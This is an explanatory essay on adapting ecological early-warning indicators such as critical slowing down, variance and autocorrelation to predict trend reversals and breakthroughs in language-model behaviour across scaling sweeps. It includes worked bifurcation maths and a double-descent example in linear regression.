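# Early-warning indicators for reversals in AI model behaviour with scale

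## Reversals in scaling trends and what a warning would have to do

An early-warning indicator is a statistic whose change people take as a sign that a system is nearing an abrupt shift. Ecologists and climate scientists developed such indicators for lakes, forests and ocean currents. AI developers train small models to predict how a much larger one will behave, but the larger model sometimes behaves in ways they had no reason to expect from the small ones. It is an open question whether the ecologists' indicators, or others that pass the same tests, could warn of such a surprise before anyone trains the larger model.

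Most of the models discussed here are language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters, or weights. Scale can mean the number of parameters, the number of tokens in the training data, or the training compute, which is the total amount of arithmetic and is roughly proportional to the product of the other two. Developers tend to increase all three together, so a claim that a behaviour "changes with scale" is incomplete if the measure of scale isn't specified.

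At each step of training, the training program takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it (the loss) and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The weights start at random values and the data arrive in a random order, both fixed by a number called the seed. Runs that differ only in their seed are called replicates, and their results differ. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained thirty small models at one configuration, and the step at which they learned to continue a repeated sequence ranged from 5,650 to 7,400.

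### Why developers extrapolate from small models

In a sweep, developers train models of several sizes with the same recipe, because they can rarely afford to train the largest one twice. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a "scaling ladder" of eight models with between 365 million and 35.6 billion active parameters (those used for any one token). The team tests each proposed change at several sizes, since improvements seen in small models often shrink as compute grows.

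This kind of exploration takes up much of the budget. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind released models took about 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models.

Extrapolation works well for loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. But loss is an average over a very large number of predictions, so a developer who wants to know whether the next model will write working code or repeat a popular falsehood needs a forecast of that particular behaviour.

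Attempts to predict how larger models will perform on downstream tasks have had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) did much better on twelve popular benchmarks, predicting accuracy at up to 6.7 times the compute with an average error of about two percentage points. However, they fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing, so the method can't be applied to a task where every small model still scores no better than guessing.

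Some irregular trends result from how the experiments were run. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are far more sensitive than large ones to hyperparameters (training settings). They could not fit a reliable loss curve with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. An apparent break in a scaling sweep may therefore be due only to poorly tuned small models.

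### Three kinds of trend break

A trend break occurs when a measured behaviour starts to respond to scale in a way that the earlier trend did not imply. The invented scores below illustrate three kinds of break, with a fourth task that has no break for comparison. Each model has ten times as many parameters as the one before it. All four tasks are multiple choice with four options, so guessing scores about 25.

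| Task | 10M | 100M | 1B | 10B | Forecast for 100B | Actual at 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 30 | 38 | 46 | 54 | 62 | 61 |
| Change of direction | 40 | 46 | 52 | 58 | 64 | 49 |
| Breakthrough | 25 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 26 | 71 |
| Gained and later lost | 25 | 41 | 59 | 75 | 92 | 28 |

The forecasts come from a straight line through the first four scores, with each tenfold increase in size as one step. On the steady task, the forecast is off by one point. On the task that changes direction, the line rises six points per step, so the forecast is 64, but the model scores 49. The forecast is off by 45 points on the breakthrough task and by 64 on the task where the model loses an ability.

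Up to 10 billion parameters, the steady task and the task that changes direction both follow straight lines with similar slopes. A more complex curve would not help tell them apart, because a straight line already fits both perfectly. Any warning would have to come from some other measurement on the same four models. Averaging obscures the changes further, because the mean over all four tasks is 53 at 10 billion parameters and 52 at 100 billion, which looks like a plateau even though three of the four tasks have departed from their earlier trends.

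A change of direction is also called a reversal, and it can go either way. Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance falls as scale grows, and they call the curve U-shaped if performance later recovers. A trend break occurs when the trend changes direction, so steady inverse scaling, in which each larger model does a little worse, is not a break and can be perfectly predictable. One example of a break is Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking and ignore how it turned out. Accuracy fell with size across several earlier models, and then GPT-4 reversed the decline. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), written by the contest's organisers, warned that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones.

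Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. These problems were selected because larger models did worse on them, and they made up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. Among models that handle both images and text, *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found the larger model ahead in 74.8% of comparisons, and the exceptions were concentrated in areas such as spatial reasoning over several images. Larger models typically see more training data as well, so model size may not be the cause of these differences.

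A breakthrough is a sudden rise in performance between neighbouring scales or checkpoints. Part of the effect comes from the scoring, as *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right, and errors in different digits are independent. A model that gets 80% of digits right will then pass about 11% of the time, and one that gets 95% right will pass about 60% of the time. The improvement in single digits is gradual, so a developer who scores them separately can see the breakthrough coming. But Lourie and colleagues point to other breakthroughs that persist when the metric is changed.

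An ability gained and later lost is a complete or nearly complete reversal. It deserves its own name because a developer who has confirmed an ability at one model size has little reason to check for it again at the next. Howe found a partial case in the smallest model of Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints. The model's score for the internal mechanism behind copying repeated text reached 0.93 and fell to 0.36 later in the same training run.

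### What ecologists measure instead

Ecologists can look for signs that a lake is about to shift to a different state, as well as extrapolating from its past condition. Some systems recover more slowly from disturbances before they shift, a symptom known as critical slowing down. A lake, for example, may take longer to return to its usual state after a storm or a warm week. The effects of old disturbances then linger and accumulate, so measurements of the lake vary more widely (higher variance) and each one resembles the one before it more closely (higher lag-1 autocorrelation). Researchers can compute both statistics without knowing the equations that govern the lake.

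Such a statistic might help a developer distinguish tasks whose scores look the same. In the invented table, for example, replicates of the 10-billion-parameter model might scatter more widely on the task about to reverse than on the steady one, though there is no guarantee that they would. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) point out in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that the standard methods depend on several assumptions about the system, that breaking one can produce both missed events and false alarms, and that it is often unclear how to check whether they hold.

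### What counts as a usable warning

A prediction that a system will tip at some unspecified time can never turn out wrong. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore insist that a forecast state whether the event will happen within a finite horizon. For a sweep, the horizon could be the next model size, and the event could be a fall of at least five points in the average score of several replicates. The forecaster has to fix both beforehand and define the event carefully. Howe at first counted an ability as present when a run reached half of its own maximum score. In one set of checkpoints, a freak value late in training shifted the maximum and the definition no longer worked, so Howe replaced it with an absolute threshold.

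Once the event is defined, scoring is mostly counting. The lead time is the gap between the alarm and the event, measured in steps, tokens, years or model sizes. The hit rate is the share of events that an alarm preceded, and an event with no alarm before it is a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without an event in which the alarm went off.

Suppose a developer tracks 100 tasks, and the scaling trend reverses on 10 of them at the next model size. An indicator raises an alarm on 8 of those 10 and on 18 of the other 90. Its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 20%, but only 8 of its 26 alarms are correct. If reversals were half as common, about one alarm in six would be correct at the same rates.

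Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more events but also produces more false alarms. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives an ROC curve. The area under it is a common summary of skill, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a single threshold, Du Plessis and colleagues recommend informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Informedness is 0.6 in the example, and it does not depend on how common reversals are.

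The best threshold depends on what precaution the alarm would trigger. If the precaution has no downside, the developer should take it without waiting for a warning. But when a false alarm means delaying an expensive run or paying for an extra model at an intermediate size, a noisy indicator may cost more than it saves. People also start to ignore an indicator that is often wrong.

This scoring requires cases in which nothing happens. An indicator that goes off in every training run has a perfect hit rate, and a study that includes only runs with breakthroughs would contain no false alarms to count. Uneventful cases are also hard to find. Some runs lack an ability only because training stopped too soon, and an alarm there may have been right. Howe dealt with this by building runs in which the ability could not form, for instance by removing all repetition from the training text so that the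 model had no reason to learn copying.

A warning must also come early enough to be more than a measurement of the change. Howe compared two alarms for the copying ability. One responded to a precursor, a structure that forms inside the model before the ability does, and the other to a drop in the training loss. Both ranked the runs from earliest to latest almost perfectly, each with a rank correlation of 0.977. But the precursor alarm came a median of 975 steps ahead, about 15% of the run, while the loss alarm came a median of only 50 steps ahead. The loss alarm was detecting the change as it occurred, and in at least one run it came 25 steps late. The equivalent mistake in a sweep is to use the 100-billion-parameter model's own scores, because by then the developer has paid for the model and can test it directly.

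### Training time and model size are different axes

Howe's alarms operate over training time, within a single run. A sweep compares models of different sizes, and Howe calls size an axis orthogonal to training time. Each checkpoint in a run is the same network as the one before it after more training, whereas developers usually train each model in a sweep from scratch. An alarm that comes 975 steps ahead lets a developer pause a run in progress, while one that comes a model size ahead could let them decide not to start the larger run.

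Published forecasts sometimes combine predicting a larger model from smaller ones with predicting the rest of a run from its early part. *Universal scaling law* (2026) predicts the final loss of a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters to within 0.3%, at about 130 times the compute of the data used for the fit. However, the fit uses three checkpoints from the first 23% of the large model's own training as well as the smaller models, and someone still deciding whether to start that run would not have those checkpoints. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tests the two kinds of prediction separately. The first 30% of a run's steps were enough to predict the rest of its curve closely. Predicting a 72-billion-parameter model from models of up to 32 billion required two numbers in the formula to be set again for the larger model, which presumably takes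 data from that model.

Behaviour can also change differently with model size than with training data. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested all eight Pythia sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training on twelve tasks, nearly all already known for inverse scaling with size. One task, Resisting Correction, requires the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistake in it. Performance across the family improved with size and training data, but the 12-billion-parameter model, after being among the best at the task, got worse as its training continued. A developer who had followed the seven smaller models throughout training would have seen no such decline. With one run per size, the decline could be peculiar to that model, but Michaelov and Bergen point to a similar result in a separate series from Anthropic, where only the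 largest model, at 52 billion parameters, began to decline on the task.

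## Why some systems slow down before they tip, and others do not

Ecologists designed their indicators for systems that sit near a stable state while small disturbances keep knocking them away from it. Meanwhile, a control parameter, which is an outside condition such as the nutrient load of a lake, changes slowly. When it passes a threshold, the stable state disappears and the system shifts abruptly to a different one. This shift is called a critical transition. A short calculation shows why recovery from disturbances should slow down before a critical transition, and why several other kinds of abrupt change happen without any slowing down.

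### Deriving the slowdown

The simplest equation with such a threshold is

dx/dt = m − x²

where x is the state of the system, measured from some reference level, and m is the control parameter. The state stops changing when x² = m, so there are two resting points, at √m and −√m. If x is slightly above √m it falls, and if it is slightly below it rises, so √m is stable. The point −√m is unstable. Anything that pushes x below it sends x down without limit, though in a real system the fall would end at some other stable state.

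The system is like a ball in a landscape, where the slope at each point gives the push on the system. The stable state is the floor of a valley, and the unstable one is the top of the neighbouring hill. As m falls towards zero, the valley gets shallower and the hilltop moves closer. At m = 0 the valley floor and the hilltop merge, and below zero there is no valley. Mathematicians call this merger a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation.

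To find the speed of recovery, write x = √m + u, where u is a small displacement from the stable state. Substituting gives

du/dt = m − (√m + u)² = −2√m·u − u²

When u is small, u² is much smaller and can be dropped, leaving du/dt = −ku, with k = 2√m. The solution is u(t) = u(0)·exp(−kt), so small disturbances decay exponentially at the recovery rate k, which goes to zero as m does.

Suppose random disturbances arrive constantly and add σ² to the variance of u per unit of time. Over a short interval dt, recovery multiplies u by 1 − k·dt, which removes a fraction of about 2k·dt of the existing variance. The variance settles where the gain equals the loss, at σ²/(2k), or σ²/(4√m). After one unit of time, a fraction exp(−k) of the old displacement remains, and the new disturbances are unrelated to it, so the lag-1 autocorrelation is exp(−2√m).

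| m | Recovery rate | Time to halve a disturbance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance, relative to m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 10 |

The changes begin well before the threshold, and the recovery rate has already halved by m = 0.25. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011) reports the same pattern in a range of ecological models, where slowing typically starts far from the threshold and the recovery rate falls smoothly to zero. The result holds for any continuous model that approaches a fold.

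The calculation assumes that disturbances are small compared with the distance to the hilltop, which is 2√m. With σ = 0.1, the standard deviation at m = 1 is 0.05 and the hilltop is 2 units away. At m = 0.01, the standard deviation would be 0.16 and the hilltop only 0.2 away, so a chance disturbance would probably have tipped the system before m got that low. So indicators can show that the margin is shrinking, but they can't predict when the system will tip.

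### The standard procedure

The most direct test is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. Researchers can rarely do this to a whole lake or climate, so they look for the statistical traces of natural disturbances in a record. In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) set out the usual steps for finding these traces and tried them on simulated data. In their model, animals graze on a plant population, and the grazing rate rises slowly past a fold at about 2.60. The plants collapsed at about step 970 of 1,000.

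The analyst first chooses a stretch of data that ends before the transition, with observations at equal intervals. The first steps of the collapse have high variance and high autocorrelation, so including them produces a "warning" that is really part of the event. Filling gaps by interpolation can create correlations that were never there. Sampling too rarely can hide the rise in autocorrelation. In the worked example, the autocorrelation between observations ten time units apart is exp(−10k), which is practically zero at m = 1 and only 0.14 at m = 0.01, so sampling that rarely would miss most of the rise shown in the table.

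The analyst next detrends the record, because a drifting average is enough to make successive values resemble each other. This means subtracting a smoothed version of the record and keeping the remainder. If the curve is too smooth, some of the drift remains, but if the bandwidth is so narrow that the curve follows the data too closely, subtracting it removes the slow fluctuations the analyst wants to measure. Dakos and colleagues used a smoothing bandwidth of 10% of the record's length. In their simulation, the narrowest bandwidths sometimes turned the expected rise in standard deviation into a fall.

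The analyst then slides a window along the record, one observation at a time, and computes each statistic inside it. A common window length is half the record, or 485 observations in this simulation. A short window gives noisy estimates. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, recommend at least 30 to 50 observations for variance or autocorrelation. A long window blends old conditions with new ones and can hide a late acceleration. If the control parameter moves quickly, no window is both long enough to give a good estimate and short enough for conditions inside it to stay roughly constant.

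The usual statistics are variance (or standard deviation), lag-1 autocorrelation and skewness, a measure of how lopsided the values are. Unlike the other two, skewness comes from an uneven restoring push. In the worked example at m = 1, a displacement of half a unit away from the hilltop produces a restoring push of 1.25, while the same displacement towards the hilltop produces a push of only 0.75. The system therefore spends more time on the side nearer the hilltop. Skewness may rise or fall before a transition, depending on which side that is.

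Other changes can distort these statistics. Random measurement error lowers the autocorrelation. If the disturbances double in size, the variance, σ²/(2k), quadruples even though the recovery rate k hasn't changed. The autocorrelation doesn't depend on σ, so checking whether both statistics rise together removes some false alarms. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add that replacing a measuring instrument partway through a record can change both statistics at once.

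Finally, the analyst tests for a trend with Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of values in the indicator series in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. In the series 1, 3, 2, 4, five pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise.

A high tau can arise by chance. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their observations, so the indicator drifts smoothly up or down even when nothing is changing, and an ordinary significance test would treat the drift as strong evidence of a trend. To account for this, Dakos and colleagues fitted a stationary model to the detrended data, simulated 1,000 records from it and counted how many showed a comparable trend. In their example, tau was 0.94 for autocorrelation, and at most one in a thousand simulated records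 showed such a trend. The p-value was 0.073 for standard deviation and 0.8 for skewness. Only autocorrelation passed the conventional 5% test at the settings they chose, even though the example was a simulation built to contain a fold and had nearly a thousand evenly spaced observations.

An analyst who tries many window lengths and smoothing bandwidths, picks the combination with the largest trend, and reports its significance as if it were the only one tried will raise too many false alarms. Dakos and colleagues repeated the analysis for windows of 25% to 75% of the record and for many smoothing bandwidths, which shows whether a result depends on one particular setting.

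### Flickering between two states

Many systems with a fold have a second stable state alongside the first for some range of the control parameter. Strong disturbances may push such a system into the second state for a while and then back, well before the first state disappears. This is called flickering, and it makes a histogram of the record bimodal, with one cluster of values for each state.

Suppose a system switches back and forth between two states a distance d apart and spends a fraction p of its time in the second. If we ignore the small fluctuations within each state, the variance is p(1 − p)d². It rises from 0.09d² at p = 0.1 to a peak of 0.25d² at p = 0.5, then falls back to 0.09d² at p = 0.9. An analyst who expects variance to keep rising could mistake this decline for a recovery when the system has nearly finished moving to the second state.

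Dakos and colleagues saw this flickering when they ran the grazing model with stronger noise over 10,000 steps. Excursions to the overgrazed state became more frequent after about step 2,000. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000, then fell because few observations were still in the original state. Autocorrelation stayed close to 1 and rose only weakly, so there was little trend to detect. They note that flickering isn't strictly an early warning, since the system has already changed state several times. But it is good evidence that a second state exists, and a permanent shift may follow if the control parameter keeps drifting in the same direction.

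### Abrupt changes without slowing down

A system slows down before it tips because the valley around its stable state gradually flattens, so a change that doesn't alter the valley's shape gives no such warning. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) sorted published cases by whether the change was abrupt, whether a stable state had lost its stability, and whether slowing down came first. Most research dealt with folds, which have all three features, but many other abrupt changes lack at least one.

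**Noise alone can cause a jump.** If m is fixed at 0.25 in the worked example, the recovery rate stays at 1 and the autocorrelation at 0.37, but a long enough run of disturbances towards the hill will eventually carry x over it. The average wait can be very long, because it grows exponentially with the height of the hill divided by σ², but nothing has to change before the jump.

Records of such jumps can still appear to contain a warning. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that die out if they fall below a certain size, and kept every parameter constant. By chance, 266 populations collapsed. The researchers cut off each of these records just before the population crossed that size and applied the standard procedure. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often in these records than in the simulations as a whole, although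 no parameter change was pushing the system toward a tipping point. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the chance of seeing the evidence if the defendant is innocent as the chance that the defendant is innocent. People make a similar mistake if they collect only records that end in a collapse, find rising indicators in many of them and conclude that the indicators predict collapse.

Another ecologist, John Drake, suggested that the pattern might still be useful for forecasting chance jumps. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied with a simulation that has only one stable state, so no transition is possible. They selected the runs that wandered unusually far from that state and found the same rise in autocorrelation and variance. The wait for a large excursion grows exponentially with the square of its size, but the time the excursion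 itself takes grows only with the logarithm of its size. During an excursion, the system therefore takes many steps in the same direction, which raises the autocorrelation, and ends up far from its usual state, which raises the variance. The indicators detect a jump already in progress, much as the loss alarm in Howe's experiments detected a new ability as it formed.

One remedy is to fit a model of an approaching fold to the data and estimate whether its control parameter is moving. Boettiger and Hastings did this for all 266 collapsed populations, and none of the estimates differed from zero. The method tests for a more specific pattern than rising variance, though they don't claim it is immune to the bias. Experiments with replicates avoid the bias completely, because the researcher also sees the runs that didn't collapse.

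**A control parameter that moves too fast.** A system can tip because its stable state moves away faster than it can follow, even if that state would be perfectly stable standing still. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, demonstrate this with a mirror image of the equation used above. Let the whole landscape slide along at speed r, so that its position is s and

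dx/dt = m − (x − s)²

The gap between the system and the landscape is w = x − s, and it obeys dw/dt = (m − r) − w², which is the original equation with m replaced by m − r. When m = 1 and r = 0.5, the system keeps up with the moving valley floor, trailing it by about 0.29. When m = 1 and r is above 1, the gap cannot settle at any value, and the system is left behind. The value of m never changes, and if the landscape stopped before the system had passed over the hill, the system would return to the valley floor at the usual rate.

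Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes state that no slowing down precedes this kind of tipping. In the example above, that is true if the speed jumps from well below m to above it. If the speed increases gradually instead, the recovery rate around the trailing path is 2√(m − r), which falls to zero as r approaches m. An observer who could separate the fluctuations from the moving average might then get a warning. But this separation is hard when the average moves fast, and there is little time to observe the recovery rate before conditions change again.

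**A sudden external shock**, if large enough, can throw the system straight into another valley. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give the examples of a forest lost to a megafire and coral bleaching after one extreme heat event. The earlier record can't show that a shock is coming, but it may show how large a shock the system could absorb. In the worked example, that size shrinks from 2 units at m = 1 to 0.2 at m = 0.01. Slow decline and shocks often act together. Dakos describes Caribbean coral reefs that were under growing stress from overfishing and pollution, although they seemed to recover from a hurricane in 1981. A disease then killed nearly all the sea urchins that kept algae in check, and algae took over. Indicators might have detected the stress, but they couldn't have predicted the disease.

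A system can switch from one state to another while both states remain stable. Suppose a dry plain is made up of many patches, each either green or bare, and each patch influences its neighbours. If one patch turns bare, the bare area may shrink or spread, depending on the rainfall. The rainfall at which the outcome changes is called the Maxwell point. Boettiger and colleagues note that it can be far from the level at which a single green patch would become unstable. The whole plain can therefore turn bare while every patch that is still green recovers quickly from small disturbances.

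The equation dx/dt = x − x³ + h has two stable states, which lie at x = −1 and x = 1 when the control parameter h is zero. At that point neither state is favoured, and the recovery rate is 2 in both. Moving h away from zero favours one state, but the other doesn't disappear until h reaches 0.38 or −0.38. If many such units are joined in a row and each pulls its neighbours towards its own state, the boundary between the two states starts to move as soon as h leaves zero, well before either state disappears. The less favoured state then loses ground even though its recovery rate is still barely below 2. The event to watch for here is the growth of a patch from a local disturbance, and the variance of the average across the whole system is a poor substitute.

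### Collapses that the indicators miss

The derivation also assumes a smooth valley. Hastings and Wysham (2010), in *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning*, argued that many ecological systems don't have one because they combine strong nonlinearities with environmental variability. Boettiger and colleagues describe one of Hastings and Wysham's models, a three-species food chain spread over six linked patches. The populations fluctuate chaotically, but within limits, and all three species survive. A small increase in environmental randomness then wipes out the top predator. As the system approaches this extinction, neither the variance nor the skewness of any population changes.

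Indicators can even move in opposite directions. In another chaotic model that Boettiger and colleagues review, prey collapse once predation passes a threshold. As predation approaches that threshold, the variance of the prey population falls while its lag-1 autocorrelation rises. An analyst who required both to rise, to avoid false alarms from growing noise, would have missed the collapse.

Even a true fold can occur without warning. A system with several variables has several recovery rates, one for each of certain directions in which a disturbance can push it, and at a fold only one of them goes to zero. Similarly, if a ball sits in a long trough that is flattening along its length while the sides stay steep, pushes against the sides still die out quickly. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found this in a model of a predator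 and its prey that counts juvenile and adult prey separately. As the predator's death rate increases, the predator population eventually collapses through a fold. Nearly all the slowing down is in the number of juvenile prey, and the number of predators gives no warning. When random disturbances affect only the adult prey, or affect all three groups identically, no variable gives a warning.

A reply, *Which System Variables Carry Robust Early Signs of Upcoming Phase Transition?* (2016), argued that this method of tracking warning signs was too limited and that one must calculate the full system's recovery rates in every direction. Doing so may well locate the signal, but it requires a model of the system, and the indicators appealed to ecologists largely because they seemed to work without one. Either way, the practical advice is to measure several variables, not only the one whose collapse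 would matter most.

In some systems, recovery speeds up before the transition. The valley can get narrower and steeper as the hilltop gets closer. Small disturbances then die out faster, so variance and autocorrelation fall, but a moderate disturbance is enough to tip the system. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report two mechanisms for this, one of them in populations that can't recover once they become too small. They recommend testing for a trend in either direction unless a model of the system predicts which to expect. A test for both directions needs a stronger trend to trigger a warning, and it would also flag a system that is only becoming more stable.

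### Slowing down before a smooth change

Slow recovery doesn't always mean that a jump is coming. Consider

dx/dt = c − 0.2x − x³

where c is the control parameter. Because 0.2x + x³ always increases with x, there is exactly one resting point for every value of c, and it is always stable. The recovery rate is 0.2 + 3x². At c = −1 the system rests at about −0.93 and recovers at a rate of 2.8, which gives a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.06. At c = 0 it rests at zero and recovers at a rate of 0.2. The autocorrelation has risen to 0.82 and the variance has increased fourteenfold. These are the warning signs of the fold at m = 0.01, with the same recovery rate and the same autocorrelation. Yet as c continues to 1, the state moves smoothly on to 0.93, the indicators fall again, and reversing c brings everything back.

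The match arises because, in both equations, a small change in the control parameter moves the resting point by the size of that change divided by the recovery rate. When recovery is slow, the state is therefore very sensitive to the control parameter, whether it responds with a steep but smooth change or a sudden jump. Boettiger and colleagues describe a grazing model by Kéfi and colleagues in which, as in the smooth example, variance and autocorrelation increase with grazing although no threshold exists. They peak less sharply than they would near a fold, but an analyst can see the shape of the peak only after the system has passed it.

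Some systems slow down before thresholds that are real but mild. A population may shrink steadily to nothing as conditions worsen, so a count would show that it had almost disappeared by the time its recovery rate reached zero. A steady state may also give way to a regular cycle that starts out tiny and grows. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signals without having any critical transition.

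For these reasons, Boettiger and colleagues think researchers need evidence of a fold before they can use slowing down as a warning. Researchers have such evidence for some well-studied lakes and for laboratory populations that they can push to collapse repeatedly. Dakos is more hopeful about systems that nobody understands in detail, but also recommends the indicators only where there is some reason to suspect a critical transition.

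## Whether the theory carries over to model size

To apply the ecologists' indicators to a sweep, a developer needs counterparts for the four parts of the theory: a state, a control parameter, random disturbances and recovery. The first three are easy to find, but recovery has no counterpart because nothing recovers from one model size to the next.

### Matching the parts

The state of a lake might be the amount of algae in it. The obvious choice for a model is its score on a task. The weights describe the model more completely, but a developer can't directly compare the weights of two models of different sizes.

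The control parameter is model size, which the developer sets at a few widely spaced values, whereas a lake's nutrient load drifts slowly. Microsoft's scaling ladder, for example, has eight models spanning a hundredfold range of active parameters, so each model has on average about twice as many as the one below it.

Disturbances come from the seed and from the batches of text, each of which pushes the weights in a slightly different direction.

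The theory's account of recovery does not carry over to model size. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters scores five points above the trend by luck. The model with 2 billion parameters starts from new random weights, so that luck does not affect its score. The lag-1 autocorrelation from one size to the next should therefore stay near zero, however close the break is. Any correlation that appears probably comes from a badly fitted trend line or from something the models share, such as their training data.

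In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) show how much a system's past can matter. They trained a network with 170 weights on data with two features. Their control parameter was the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Under a strong penalty, the network learned only one feature. When they weakened the penalty and kept training the same network, it abruptly learned the second feature after about 5,500 epochs (passes through the training data). A network that started from random weights under the weak penalty learned both features in about 10 epochs. A lake's condition also depends on its past, but the models in a sweep are like the second network, each starting from random weights.

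A sweep is therefore closer to an experiment in which an ecologist keeps separate populations under different constant conditions. The ecologist could not meaningfully compute an autocorrelation from one population to the next, but could keep several replicates under each condition and see where they vary most, or disturb each population and time its recovery.

Both measurements have equivalents for models. A developer can train several models of each size from different random seeds and measure the spread of their scores. Or they can take one trained model of each size, nudge its weights, resume training and time how long the loss takes to return to its earlier level. The second method needs only one full training run per size, but the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, has to be the same for every model, or the recovery times won't be comparable.

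### A reversal that can be calculated

Linear regression shows what these measurements could reveal, because its average error is known exactly at every model size. A linear model multiplies each of p input features by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are n = 1,000 training examples, the features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the answers contain noise with variance 1. Suppose also that the answers depend only on features that every model in the sweep includes, so larger models add only irrelevant features.

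The excess error is the average squared error on new examples, minus the unavoidable noise. For least-squares fitting, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give a formula that in this case reduces to

excess error = p/(n − p − 1)

for p up to 998. The error grows as p approaches n because the model has almost enough weights to fit every training example exactly, noise included.

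Gradient descent also slows down. The weights have a separate recovery rate in each direction, given by an eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how much the training inputs vary in that direction. Where the inputs hardly vary, the data barely constrain the weights. Advani and Saxe (2017) show in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* that these directions are the slowest to learn and the worst affected by noise. With p weights and n training examples, the smallest eigenvalue is close to (1 − √(p/n))². *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2021) connects this standard result to the rise in error.

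| Features (p) | Excess error | 1/error | Smallest eigenvalue | Time to halve the slowest disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 8.99 | 0.47 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.086 | 8.1 |
| 800 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 0.011 | 62 |
| 900 | 9.1 | 0.11 | 0.0026 | 263 |

Near p = n, recovery takes about four times as long each time the distance to p = n halves. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) identifies this as critical slowing down. So slowing down can precede a reversal in behaviour with model size, even though every model is trained separately.

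The reversal comes just after p = n. Many sets of weights now fit the training examples exactly, and the usual method gives the set with the smallest weights overall. If the signal in the answers also has variance 1, the excess error falls from about 10.2 at p = 1,100 to 2.3 at 1,500 and 1.5 at 2,000. This is called double descent because in many settings the error also falls at first, while the model is still gaining useful features. The second descent can end lower than the first. For 40 examples and 100 weakly useful features added in random order, the formula from Belkin and colleagues gives a total error that starts at 1.04 with no features, rises to a peak, and ends at 0.67 with all 100.

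### Forecasting the peak from small models

A developer who knew the formula could predict the peak from models far below it. Turning the formula upside down gives

1/error = 999/p − 1

so plotting 1/error against 1/p produces a straight line that reaches zero at p = 999, where the error becomes infinite. Two points are enough to draw it. Between p = 100 and p = 200, 1/p falls from 0.01 to 0.005 and 1/error falls from 8.99 to 4.00. Continuing the line puts the peak at 999, five times the size of the larger model. By contrast, a straight line through the two errors themselves predicts an error of only 1.2 at p = 900, where the true value is 9.1.

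The method fails if the developer plots the wrong quantity. Suppose the developer doesn't know how much noise the answers contain and uses the total error, which is 1.11 at p = 100 and 1.25 at p = 200. A straight line through the reciprocals of these numbers, again plotted against 1/p, never reaches zero, so the developer would predict that the error will level off at about 1.43. For total error the correct horizontal axis is p, not 1/p, but the developer can't tell which to use from the two measurements.

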